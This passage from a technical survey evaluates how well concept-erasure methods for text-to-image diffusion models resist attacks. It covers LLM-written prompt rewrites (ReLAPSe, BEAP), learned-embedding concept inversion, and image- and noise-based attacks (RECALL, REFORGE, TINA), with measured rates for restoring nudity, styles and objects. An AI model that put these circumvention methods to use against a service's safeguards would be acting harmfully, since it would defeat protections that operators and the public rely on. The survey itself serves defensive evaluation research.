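Against this attack, AdvUnlearn was little better than ESD, and it was worse for Van Gogh's style, where the specialised attacker succeeded on 74% of prompts against AdvUnlearn and 44% against ESD. The erasers that resisted best on nudity had no adversarial training. The attack succeeded on 19.01% of prompts against EraseDiff, 58.45% against SalUn and 62.68% against ScissorHands. But EraseDiff and ScissorHands are poor examples to follow, because in the AdvUnlearn tests their nudity versions had FIDs of 233.31 and 128.53 and produced much the same picture whatever the prompt.

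The set-up favours the attacker. The language model writes several prompts for each test case, and the success rate counts the case as a success if any one of them works. The specialised version also stops when it finds a prompt that works, which gives it a further selection advantage. The ReLAPSe paper describes no held-out set for the shared policy, so its results show that one policy can cover many targets, but not that it would work on new ones.

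The comparison figures come from other papers and are inconsistent. With no attack, AdvUnlearn's rate on nudity is 7.70% in one of the paper's tables and 21.10% in another. In the second table, P4D reaches only 5.6% against AdvUnlearn, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 19.72%. Against ESD, P4D reaches 29.5% in that table and 71.27% in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. The same attack's success rate can evidently vary by a factor of two or three depending on how a team runs it, but this doesn't come close to explaining a rise from around 21% to 84% or more. In the same table, an earlier attack called ZIUM also scored high against AdvUnlearn, reaching 91.5% on nudity, 88% on Van Gogh's style, 70% on churches and 60% on parachutes. Ring-A-Bell reached 2.8% on nudity and 0% on the other three concepts.

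The nudity figures are also hard to compare between attacks, because many of the original test prompts are ambiguous and a free rewrite can be more explicit. In one published example, the language model turned a terse request for an oil painting into an openly sexual description of a woman. Nudity in response to either prompt is a failure of erasure, but the comparison is between a milder request under UnlearnDiffAtk and a stronger one under ReLAPSe. The church and parachute results are easier to compare, since the original prompts already name those objects outright.

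### BEAP: the attacker sees only the images

ReLAPSe needs a copy of the model, but BEAP, the attack in *Erased but Exploitable*, needs only the ability to send prompts and see the resulting images, as an ordinary customer of an online service can. Komaei Koma and colleagues give a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the original prompt and 20 everyday words related to the concept. To find the words, they take pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the concept is present, average the differences between their CLIP vectors, and pick the vocabulary words closest to that average direction. They do this with a separately downloaded encoder rather than the victim model's.

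In each round, the language model is instructed to write ten paraphrases that describe the concept without naming it. The erased generator then generates a picture from each paraphrase. Separate scoring models rate each picture on whether it shows the concept, how well it fits the original prompt and its visual quality. The language model receives three of the prompts with their scores before it writes the next ten. The search runs for at most ten rounds, so it uses up to 100 pictures per test prompt.

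Receler was the only robust eraser in the test. A second detector, not used in the search, judged whether nudity had returned. To count in the strict column, a picture must also pass the thresholds for fit and quality.

| Attack on Receler, nudity | Nudity present | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 61% | 0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 70% | 20% |
| BEAP | 99% | 55% |

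BEAP scored 99% with up to a hundred attempts per prompt, while the unerased Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored only 50% on the same prompts because it drew one picture for each. Some of the difference between BEAP and the other rows must therefore come from the number of attempts. A fairer baseline would give the attacker the same number of paraphrases without feedback, but Komaei Koma and colleagues did not report one. Their strict criterion is also not fully independent of the attack, since two of its three scores guided the search.

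A smaller experiment with golf balls is more convincing. All 50 original prompts contained the words "golf ball". The unerased model drew a golf ball for 98% of them, and the model erased with Receler drew none. Ring-A-Bell brought golf balls back on 8% of prompts and BEAP on 92%, according to a classifier that had not guided the search. BEAP still reached 86% without its list of related words, so most of its success came from paraphrasing and feedback.

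Surprisingly, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on more prompts against Receler (70%) than against ESD (61%) or MACE (22%), neither of which uses adversarial training. Unaltered prompts succeeded less often against Receler than against ESD (26% against 46%), but Receler lost that advantage once an attacker optimised the prompts. Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that Receler's inner attack helped against ChatGPT's paraphrases therefore seems to hold only for paraphrases that nobody has selected for their success against the eraser.

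BEAP's prompts would also be harder to filter. A gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, 51% of the original prompts, and only 26% of BEAP's. A service could block much of the text from attacks like Ring-A-Bell with a simple check on whether a prompt reads like language, but that check would do little against BEAP.

### TEA: similar scores without an inner attack

The comparisons in *TEA* test a different assumption, that a model must be trained on adversarial prompts to resist them. TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) retrains the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does, but without searching for attacks. Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts that contain nudity and five versions of each that keep the scene but drop the nudity. A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their encoded vectors, while the encoder learns to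 produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish. Training takes about five seconds.

They support the method with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that the model draws the concept for a random prompt that asks for it, and $R_{\neg c}$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c\le R_{\neg c}+\tfrac12\,d,$$

where $d$ measures how well the best classifier in a suitable class could separate the two kinds of prompt after encoding. If nothing can separate them, asking for the concept gains the user nothing. The bound is about averages over a distribution of prompts, however. An attacker looks for rare exceptions, and a low average leaves room for them.

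Farashah and colleagues compared erasers on Stable Diffusion v1.4 using ready-made prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. AdvUnlearn was the only adversarially trained robust eraser they tested.

| Method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% |
| ESD | 45.60% | 26.17% | 26.10% | 32.62% |
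| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% |

Attacks with ready-made prompts rarely succeed against AdvUnlearn, but they also rarely succeed against a method that never saw an attack in training. Low rates on these sets therefore don't show that the attack used in training made the eraser robust. They also don't predict what happens when an attacker adapts. P4D succeeded on 19.72% of prompts when Zhang and colleagues ran it on AdvUnlearn itself, and on 1.10% with the ready-made set, although the two tests also used different prompts. Similarly, in the TEA paper, attacks on GLoCE, an eraser that adds small gated modules to the denoiser, succeeded on an average of 3.10% of the ready-made prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 38%. Against TEA, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 4%.

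One of TEA's ablations helps explain why prompt attacks can succeed in so many ways. Farashah and colleagues marked the words that carry the concept in every training prompt and retrained the encoder on those positions alone. The success rate of the MMA-Diffusion prompts rose from 1.20% to 28.30%. The encoder mixes information between words, so the vectors of neighbouring words also contain a trace of the concept, which the denoiser can use.

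TEA was also tested on Stable Diffusion v3.5, a newer model with a transformer as its denoiser and an additional kind of text encoder. The ready-made prompts succeeded on 42.79% of attempts against the unerased model, less than half their rate on version 1.4, presumably because they suit the older model better. TEA lowered this to 7.49%, compared with 24.86% for DES, which also retrains the encoder, and 25.10% for SAFREE, which intervenes while the model runs. No adversarially trained eraser was tested, so these results don't show how AdvUnlearn or its relatives would do on a current architecture.

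### Where protection weakens

The 2026 evaluations tested few of the robust erasers. ReLAPSe and the TEA comparison tested AdvUnlearn, and BEAP tested Receler. None of the three tested RACE, RECE or STEREO.

AdvUnlearn appears to give real protection against an attacker who keeps the original prompt and adds a few optimised tokens, but very little against one who can write any prompt. The church results isolate this difference better than the nudity results do, because both attacks start from prompts that ask for a church and score tokens by how well the erased model can denoise a picture of one. UnlearnDiffAtk had a success rate of 8%, and ReLAPSe had one of at least 92%. The attacks differ in how widely they search and how many tries they get, and the published figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

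The range of the attacks used in training probably matters a good deal. AdvUnlearn, Receler and RACE all train against attacks that stay close to the concept's name, so a long description that evokes the concept without naming it can be far from anything tried in training. BEAP, whose instructions forbid the name, succeeded against Receler with such descriptions. Range is not the full explanation, since one of ReLAPSe's published rewrites still contains the concept's name, "parachute".

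RECE, STEREO and one variant of AdvUnlearn would be good tests of this, because their inner attacks replace the name with a new vector. Zhang and colleagues decided against that AdvUnlearn variant and used the prefix instead.

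## Do they resist learned embeddings?

The prompt attacks described so far can only combine word pieces already in the text encoder's vocabulary. Concept inversion avoids that limit by learning a new token embedding. AdvUnlearn stops most attacks that add optimised tokens to a prompt, but in published tests concept inversion succeeds against it in 24% to 95% of attempts. STEREO resists concept inversion far better, but it was trained on that attack.

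### How concept inversion works

Textual inversion, a personalisation technique published in 2022, lets a user teach a generator a new "word" for something of their own from a few photographs. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) applied it to models from which a concept had supposedly been erased.

The attacker first collects example pictures of the erased concept. Pham and colleagues used 6 for a painting style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object. The attacker then adds a placeholder word to the vocabulary, with an embedding $v$ that may take any values. Training adds known noise to the latent of an example picture and asks the erased model to predict that noise from a prompt containing the placeholder. The prediction error shows how to change $v$ so that the next prediction is better:

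$$v^*=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $c_v$ stands for the prompt vectors that the text encoder computes when $v$ takes the placeholder's position. The loss is the same one that originally trained the denoiser, but the attack keeps the weights $\theta$ frozen and changes only $v$. The attack is white-box, but Pham and colleagues excluded attackers who change the weights, since they could trivially restore the concept by training the model further on the example pictures.

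*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) points out that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises the same loss as concept inversion, so the two attacks differ mainly in the inputs they may return. With a vocabulary of $L$ word pieces and $k$ free positions, a prompt attack has $L^k$ possible answers, but each position must hold one of $L$ fixed points in the embedding space. Concept inversion can also use any point between them or far outside them. For a single position, the best learned vector is at least as good as the best word piece, because the word pieces are among the values it may take. An eraser could suppress every word in a dictionary and still leave most of the embedding space untouched.

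The continuous search is also easier to run because gradient descent can move a vector directly, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk must keep scores for all the word pieces and repeatedly use them to pick specific ones. But UnlearnDiffAtk has advantages too. It fills several positions and fits them to each test prompt separately, while concept inversion typically learns one vector and uses it in every prompt.

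### Seven early erasers

Pham and colleagues attacked all seven erasers for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Five change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, only steer sampling. None of the seven used adversarial training, so the results are a baseline for the robust erasers that followed.

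| Measure, averaged over the seven erasers | Unerased model | Erased, ordinary prompts | Erased, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in which a classifier recognised the object (ten classes) | 77.9% | 9.89% | 57.94% |
| Pictures in which a detector recognised the celebrity (two people) | 90.9% | 8.15% | 67.13% |
| Exposed body parts detected (average count) | 99.75 | 26.2 | 170.93 |

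In the last row, the attacked models appear to produce more nudity than the unerased model. This probably reflects more explicit prompts, because the attack put its learned token in front of all 4,703 test prompts. The unerased model received the same prompts without the token and generated exposed body parts for only 382 of them.

Results also varied widely around the averages. The learned embedding brought parachutes back in 94.2% of pictures from the ESD model but golf balls in only 28.6%. It recovered no churches or English springers from the Forget-Me-Not models that had erased them. Pham and colleagues examined some of the models that resisted the attack and found that they sometimes drew unrelated subjects badly too.

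Standard concept inversion did not work against Negative Prompt and had similar trouble with Safe Latent Diffusion. Pham and colleagues then changed the loss so that the learned embedding would counteract each method's steering. The adapted attack recovered objects in 76.2% and 79.5% of pictures, respectively, more than for any eraser that changes the model's weights. The standard attack had failed because it was poorly matched to these defences, so an evaluation that used only that attack would have ranked the two weakest erasers as the strongest.

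### Does the attack find the concept or teach it?

Textual inversion was designed to add new concepts to generators, so a successful attack might be adding the erased concept rather than recovering it. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar to explain AdvUnlearn's weaker results against concept inversion, saying that the technique can represent objects absent from the model's training data.

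Pham and colleagues ran two checks on whether textual inversion teaches a model a concept it lacks, rather than recovering one it already has. They tried it on four film characters, two that appear often in a huge public collection of training images and two that appear rarely or never. It worked much worse for the rare pair. They also trained small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one on all ten and one without zeros, and textual inversion reproduced zeros less well in the second model. Both checks compare example pictures and give no success rates, and the weaker results don't rule out that textual inversion partly teaches the concept.

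A further result suggests that erasure often changes which inputs produce a concept. An embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. Pham and colleagues concluded that the early erasers behaved like input filters, which block familiar prompts but leave the model able to draw the concept.

One vector holds far too little information to describe a set of images, so most of their content must come from the denoiser. But the erased concept need not have survived intact. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inversion reconstructs the target from what the model retains about closely related concepts. The distinction matters little to someone who just wants the pictures to stop, but it matters for claims that the concept has left the weights.

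### AdvUnlearn's own results

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with concept inversion on the same six concepts that they had tested with UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Concept inversion did better than the prompt attack on every concept, by 18 to 36 percentage points. Judging by the prompt attack alone, almost nothing of Van Gogh's style would have seemed recoverable. The comparison does not include plain ESD, so it doesn't show how much of AdvUnlearn's remaining resistance comes from adversarial training.

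### STEREO's comparison

Srivatsan and colleagues supplied that missing baseline for nudity, using 95 strongly sexual prompts from the standard collection of unsafe prompts. For Van Gogh's style and tench, they generated 500 images each from a single fixed prompt. The last three columns refer to concept inversion.

| Model | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity | Van Gogh | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
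| No erasure | 90.27% | 94.73% | 68.00% | 97.20% |
| ESD | 43.15% | 86.31% | – | – |
| RACE | 30.68% | 83.15% | 95.60% | 92.60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 66.31% | 51.80% | 91.00% |
| UCE | 70.52% | 70.52% | – | – |
| RECE | 53.08% | 46.31% | 55.20% | 93.60% |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 4.21% | 17.00% | 9.78% |

RACE continues training from ESD, so the difference between them shows roughly what RACE's adversarial training adds. Concept inversion succeeded on three fewer of the 95 prompts against RACE than against ESD. AdvUnlearn also uses the ESD loss, but applies it to the text encoder. Its advantage over ESD shrinks from 40 points against UnlearnDiffAtk to 20 against concept inversion. Ablating Concepts and MACE, which use no adversarial training, scored the same as AdvUnlearn on nudity, 66.31%.

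RECE is an exception. It improved on UCE by 24 points against concept inversion, which has the larger search space, but by only 17 against the prompt attack. It is unclear from the results why RECE gained more than RACE and AdvUnlearn. The gain did not extend to tench, where all three methods lost almost all their protection.

AdvUnlearn looks much worse here than in its own paper. For tench, the rate is 91% instead of 24%. Differences between the tests could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues inserted the learned embedding into 50 varied prompts written by a language model, while Srivatsan and colleagues used one short sentence containing little besides the learned token. In a longer prompt, the other words also affect the picture, so the learned token has less influence. An attacker can choose the short sentence, so the higher figure is closer to the relevant worst case.

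STEREO was trained on concept inversion, so its low scores show that wider training helps, but they can't show resistance to unseen attacks. The example pictures differed between training and testing, so the protection at least held when the attack searched again from new examples. It also held against UnlearnDiffAtk, which STEREO was not trained on, but that attack searches a narrower set of embeddings.

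### What the saved embeddings contribute

Srivatsan and colleagues varied the number of saved embeddings that STEREO's final erasure targets in addition to the concept's name. This separates the effect of the wider search from that of the erasure loss:

| Saved embeddings, nudity | Concept inversion | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.31% | 11.58 |
| One | 8.42% | 13.09 |
| Two | 4.21% | 15.70 |

Even without any saved embeddings, STEREO did much better than ESD, which had a rate of 86.31%, so about half of STEREO's total improvement came from the new loss with its anchor concepts. Adding the first saved embedding produced nearly all the rest.

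The loss mattered just as much when the embeddings stayed the same. Srivatsan and colleagues used the adversarial prompts from the first stage with two older erasure losses. With the ESD loss, concept inversion succeeded on 35.78% of prompts and FID rose to 38.06. With the loss from Ablating Concepts, which redirects an unwanted concept to a chosen substitute, the attack succeeded on 86.31%. A high attack success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the inner search was too narrow, because an eraser can find useful attacks in training and still fail to generalise from them.

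More rounds of ordinary adversarial training were not enough. During STEREO's first stage, the success rate of concept inversion attacks fell from 89.47% after the first step to 54.73% after the last, but by then image quality had worsened to an FID of 50.32.

### The 2025 retest

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten narrower concepts when they introduced their eraser, SuMa. Like STEREO, SuMa runs concept inversion for several rounds and collects the resulting embeddings. It then redirects the space they span towards a nearby, more general concept. For example, the character Grumpy Cat becomes an ordinary cat. Each cell below gives the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, then that of concept inversion, both for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

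| Model | Three object classes | Three celebrities | Van Gogh's style | Three characters | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 74% / 84% | 86% / 91% | 82% / 86% | 94% / 97% | 17.04 |
| RACE | 17% / 74% | 47% / 78% | 6% / 82% | 6% / 95% | 21.32–26.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% / 76% | 52% / 77% | 3% / 83% | 3% / 95% | 17.53–18.47 |
| STEREO | 5% / 5% | 3% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 3% | 26.33–28.04 |
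| SuMa | 8% / 12% | 18% / 9% | 7% / 5% | 19% / 17% | 17.18–22.34 |

AdvUnlearn and RACE remained vulnerable to concept inversion in every category. The contrast was sharpest for characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2), where AdvUnlearn's rate rose from 3% under the prompt attack to 95% under concept inversion. Ablating Concepts, which has no adversarial training, had a rate of 97% under concept inversion. Three teams have run concept inversion against AdvUnlearn's erasure of Van Gogh's style and obtained 28%, 51.80% and 83%. The rate evidently depends on the set-up, but even the lowest figure is far above the 2% or 3% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

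STEREO also resisted learned embeddings in this second test, but its image quality was much worse, with an FID of 26 to 28 compared with about 16 in its own paper. The unerased model also scored worse in the retest (17.04 instead of 14.13), so differences in measurement explain perhaps three points of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues had to reimplement STEREO and were comparing it with their own competing method, so their estimate of the loss in image quality is less certain than their finding that STEREO resists the attack. SuMa's results need the same qualification as STEREO's, since both methods trained on embeddings found by concept inversion.

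Adversarial training may not always be necessary to resist learned embeddings. An eraser called DUO edits unsafe pictures into harmless ones and trains the model to prefer the edited versions, without searching for attacks. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, concept inversion succeeded against DUO on only 7% of attempts for nudity, but on 65% to 92% for the narrower concepts. They attribute the difference to how clearly the edited picture differs from the original. Adding clothes to a naked person is a clear change, whereas an ordinary cat still looks very similar to Grumpy Cat.

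### How much of the embedding space must training cover?

Nguyen and colleagues also investigated why erasing one learned embedding does so little. They ran textual inversion on the unerased model and saved many versions of the embedding during training, all of which could produce the concept. Erasing one version stopped the others from producing it too. The cosine similarity between the erased version and the others ranged from 0.6 to 1, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

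They then attacked this erased model with concept inversion, which found new embeddings that restored the concept. The new embeddings' similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. The erasure had therefore covered only a region around its target, and embeddings outside that region could still produce the concept. Nguyen and colleagues proposed that a concept occupies a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) and that an eraser must therefore cover enough of those directions.

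To measure coverage, they collected embeddings $x_1,x_2,\dots$ over successive rounds of erasing and attacking. For each later embedding $x_j$, they computed

$$\cos\big(x_j,\ P_t\,x_j\big),$$

where $P_t$ projects a vector onto the subspace spanned by the first $t$ embeddings. A value near 1 means that the earlier embeddings already account for most of the new one's direction. The average passed 0.6 at $t=3$. When they erased the first two embeddings with STEREO's second stage, concept inversion still succeeded on 85.32% of attempts. With three, it succeeded on 3.21%, and UnlearnDiffAtk on 1.52%.

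This fits the poor results of RACE, whose inner attack stays in a small box around the concept's name. It is less certain that a similarity of 0.6 or a set of three embeddings is a general threshold. STEREO reached 8.42% on nudity with only one saved embedding. Nguyen and colleagues found a single vector with a similarity above 0.6 to all three collected embeddings. Erasing that vector disabled all three, but a new attack still restored the concept. Similarity can therefore help predict which known embeddings an erasure will disable, but it doesn't show that a new attack will fail.

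### A way around the text encoder

All the concept-inversion results for AdvUnlearn come from attacks whose learned embedding passes through its retrained text encoder. Because Zhang and colleagues left the denoiser unchanged, an attacker can recover the base model by putting the original encoder back, or get the same effect by computing prompt vectors with that encoder elsewhere and passing them straight to the denoiser. Neither route requires a search for adversarial inputs, but an ordinary customer of an online service would not normally have the necessary control over the model's components. This weakness matters most for a developer who wants to release erased weights and has never released the original model, because the AdvUnlearn weights would include the complete original denoiser. RACE, RECE and STEREO edit the denoiser, so restoring the text encoder would not undo their erasure.

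## Do they resist attacks that start from a picture of the concept?

They usually do not. No robust eraser searches over pictures or starting noise during training, and attacks through these inputs brought nudity back from AdvUnlearn, Receler, RECE and STEREO in about 60% to 80% of tests. These rates are harder to interpret than those for prompts and learned embeddings, because an erased model that returns a parachute when given a picture of one may only be copying its input.

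### How a picture gets past the prompt

Stable Diffusion accepts a picture as well as a prompt. The autoencoder compresses the picture into a latent $z_0$, and the sampler adds noise $\epsilon$ to it before the denoiser starts work:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so a larger $t$ leaves less of the picture and gives the prompt more influence. In either case, the latent contains traces of the picture before the first denoising step, and the denoiser was originally trained to turn such traces into a clean image.

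In an image-conditioned attack, the attacker submits a specially prepared picture with an ordinary prompt. A latent attack uses noise inversion to compute the starting noise from which the erased model regenerates a given picture.

How well an eraser can resist either kind of attack depends partly on whether it changes the denoiser. RECE and STEREO edit the denoiser's weights, and Receler adds modules to it, but AdvUnlearn leaves it unchanged.

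### RECALL: an optimised picture beside the prompt

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, introduced an image-conditioned attack called RECALL. It is white-box and needs one reference picture of the erased concept, which could come from the internet or another generator. The prompt stays as it is. RECALL searches for a latent $z$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise as it does for the reference picture's latent $z_{\text{ref}}$:

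$$\min_{z}\ \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{ref},t},c,t)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_{\text{ref},t}$ are the two latents after the same noise is added to both. The search goes through 50 denoising steps, starting with the noisiest, and stops as soon as the concept reappears. The decoder then turns the latent into a picture, which the attacker submits with the prompt.

Much of the reference can reach the final picture by this route. The search starts from a blend of 25% reference and 75% random noise, and its objective is smallest when $z$ equals the reference latent. Every five steps, RECALL also replaces 5% of the current latent with the reference. Over a full run, this mixing alone would close about 40% of the remaining gap between the latent and the reference. If blending latents is roughly equivalent to blending pictures, the reference's share would grow from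 25% to about 55%. Most successful searches stop well before a full run ends.

Liu and colleagues attacked ten erasers on four concepts. They also measured what the prompt and the reference picture achieve without any optimisation. These are the results for the three robust erasers they tested:

| Erased concept | Eraser | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Prompt and picture | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
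| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 1.41% | 4.23% | 7.04% | 60.56% |
| Nudity | RECE | 7.04% | 14.08% | 14.79% | 59.86% |
| Nudity | Receler | 8.45% | 6.34% | 20.42% | 78.87% |
| Van Gogh's style | AdvUnlearn | 24% | 0% | 10% | 92% |
| Van Gogh's style | RECE | 74% | 0% | 32% | 100% |
| Van Gogh's style | Receler | 20% | 0% | 24% | 92% |
| Church | AdvUnlearn | 0% | 8% | 4% | 62% |
| Church | RECE | 4% | 18% | 4% | 46% |
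| Church | Receler | 2% | 16% | 2% | 20% |
| Parachute | AdvUnlearn | 4% | 88% | 52% | 94% |
| Parachute | RECE | 2% | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| Parachute | Receler | 2% | 88% | 32% | 94% |

Given an unoptimised picture of a parachute and no prompt, the models generated a parachute 86% to 88% of the time. RECALL raised that rate by at most six percentage points, so its high success rates for parachutes are almost no evidence that the models retain the concept.

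Adding the parachute prompt to the plain picture lowered the parachute rate to between 32% and 52%. The erased model steers away from parachutes only when prompted for one, as would be expected if training against prompt vectors mainly changed how the model reacts to prompts.

Only ESD resisted the plain parachute picture, which produced a parachute on 20% of attempts, compared with 84% to 96% for the other nine erasers. This may be because one variant of ESD changes layers that act regardless of the prompt. But when the picture was combined with the prompt, ESD still produced a parachute on 94% of attempts.

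Churches and nudity make better tests, since the picture alone rarely produced either. Against AdvUnlearn, RECALL recovered churches on 62% of prompts, compared with 8% for the picture alone, so copying the picture doesn't explain the result. Receler resisted the attacks on churches much better. RECALL succeeded on 20% of 50 prompts, only four percentage points above the picture alone, and concept inversion succeeded on 26%. But Receler was the weakest of the three on nudity.

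A lenient criterion inflates the Van Gogh figures. Liu and colleagues counted a picture as a success if Van Gogh was among the style classifier's top ten guesses, and by that standard RECE failed on 74% of prompts with no attack. Starting from a picture also added almost nothing for this concept. Across the ten erasers, RECALL averaged 97.4%, against 97.2% for the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk.

RECALL also gets more attempts than the controls. It can try many times per prompt, stopping at the first success, while the plain picture appears to have had one try. A fairer control would generate the same number of images from the plain picture and prompt, with fresh random noise each time. The search pulls towards the reference, but submitting the reference itself with the prompt restored nudity on only 7.04% of prompts for AdvUnlearn. Repeated attempts, the leftover noise in the picture or the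 search itself could each explain part of the rise to 60.56%.

### Does RECALL copy the reference?

Liu and colleagues tested the copying objection in several ways, though only on ESD and UCE. The attack didn't depend on one particular reference picture, since three others worked about as well as the original. On ESD, for example, the success rate for nudity ranged from 71.83% to 86.62% across the four pictures.

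The attack's success depends on what the picture shows. In the nudity test, success fell towards the level of the prompt alone when the reference was a bird or a clothed person. Pictures of people in swimwear worked better, and one of a man worked better than one of a woman. The nudity detector counts an exposed male chest as a success, so the man's picture may already have met the criterion, and its result may not show the model filling in what the reference leaves out.

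The success rate also rose with the share of the reference in the starting picture, levelling off at around 30%. Liu and colleagues chose 25% because the outputs matched their prompts best at that setting.

The RECALL paper's main argument against copying is that the attack's outputs were more varied than pictures generated from the reference alone and about as varied as pictures generated from prompts alone. However, the outputs also came from different prompts, and prompts that describe different scenes will produce varied pictures even when the concept comes from the reference. Diversity therefore rules out near-duplicates of the reference, but it doesn't show whether the reference or the prompt supplied the concept.

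### REFORGE: the same route without the weights

RECALL requires the erased model's weights, but *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its attacker can only send pictures and prompts to the erased model and look at the results, with a limit of ten generations. The attacker runs the rest of the computation on a public generator.

REFORGE first reduces a reference picture to a rough painting in a few flat colours, which keeps the layout but loses the detail. It then adjusts the painting so that its latent $z_{\text{adv}}$ moves closer to the reference's:

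$$\min\ \frac1n\,\big\|z_{\text{adv}}-z_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of entries in the latent. A mask taken from the public generator's cross-attention layers concentrates the changes on the regions that the prompt's concept occupies. The erased model plays no part in this objective, which only compares two compressed pictures. REFORGE therefore doesn't search for a weakness in a particular eraser. It puts some of the reference's detail back into a sketch and relies on the erased model to finish the job.

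AdvUnlearn was the only robust eraser in the main comparison. MACE, which edits the denoiser without adversarial training, makes an instructive contrast:

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn, prompt alone | AdvUnlearn, REFORGE | MACE, prompt alone | MACE, REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 4.66% | 62.66% | 24.00% | 14.66% |
| Parachute | 4.44% | 57.77% | 6.66% | 11.11% |
| Van Gogh's style | 14.58% | 20.83% | 83.33% | 83.33% |

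The black-box text attacks that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison never exceeded a 12.50% success rate against AdvUnlearn. A customer of a service that accepts pictures could thus use REFORGE to recover nudity and parachutes that these text attacks could not, in about 35 seconds of computation per picture. The style result is much weaker, because when Zou and colleagues required Van Gogh to be the classifier's top prediction, REFORGE succeeded on only three more of the 48 prompts than the unaltered prompts did.

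MACE resisted REFORGE far better than AdvUnlearn did on nudity and parachutes, although MACE was not trained against attacks. Where in the model an eraser makes its changes may matter more here than whether it was trained adversarially. MACE's advantage did not extend to RECALL, a stronger attack that succeeded against it on 71.83% of nudity prompts and every parachute prompt.

The REFORGE comparison includes text attacks but not the plain reference or the unoptimised painting. Each test case had its own reference picture, and Zou and colleagues discarded any that did not visibly show the concept. Given RECALL's parachute controls, much of the 57.77% for parachutes could come directly from the reference.

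### Noise inversion and the search for "memories"

Latent attacks control the starting noise instead of submitting a picture. They use a sampler called DDIM, which can run without fresh randomness, so that the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. At each step, DDIM estimates the clean latent $\hat z_0$ and then moves to the next, lower noise level:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t).$$

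Noise inversion runs this process backwards, from a picture's latent $z_0$ to the starting noise $z_T$. The attacker needs the model's weights and control over the sampler.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested nine erasers, of which AdvUnlearn was the only robust one, on up to six concepts each. They reasoned that if a model has forgotten a concept, no plausible starting noise should lead to a good picture of it. They inverted pictures of the erased concept, with their captions as prompts, and measured how accurately the model redrew each picture and how plausible the noise was.

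For accuracy they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel. All nine erasers allowed accurate reconstructions, with an average PSNR of about 25 decibels or more. For plausibility, they computed each starting noise's negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the normal distribution from which the sampler ordinarily draws. They then compared the erased concept's pictures, $E$, with ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, $R$:

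$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution must shift to match another, and $\mathcal N$ is genuine random noise. A value near 1 means the erased concept's starting points are as plausible as those of ordinary photographs. A successful eraser should produce a high value. Rusanovsky and colleagues found a maximum of 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many erasers scored about the same as the unerased model.

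They also looked for several starting points for the same picture by adjusting the latents of ten unrelated photographs until each decoded to the target picture, then inverting the results. On ESD models, the starting points were far apart, with average cosine distances of 0.58 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for a tench. An eraser could not block the picture by remapping one starting point, because the same procedure would produce others.

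### TINA: no text at all

The erased model steers away from prompts that name the concept, which weakens text-guided inversion as an attack. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an empty prompt both to find the noise and to regenerate the picture.

Without a prompt, standard inversion becomes too inaccurate. Rearranging the DDIM step gives

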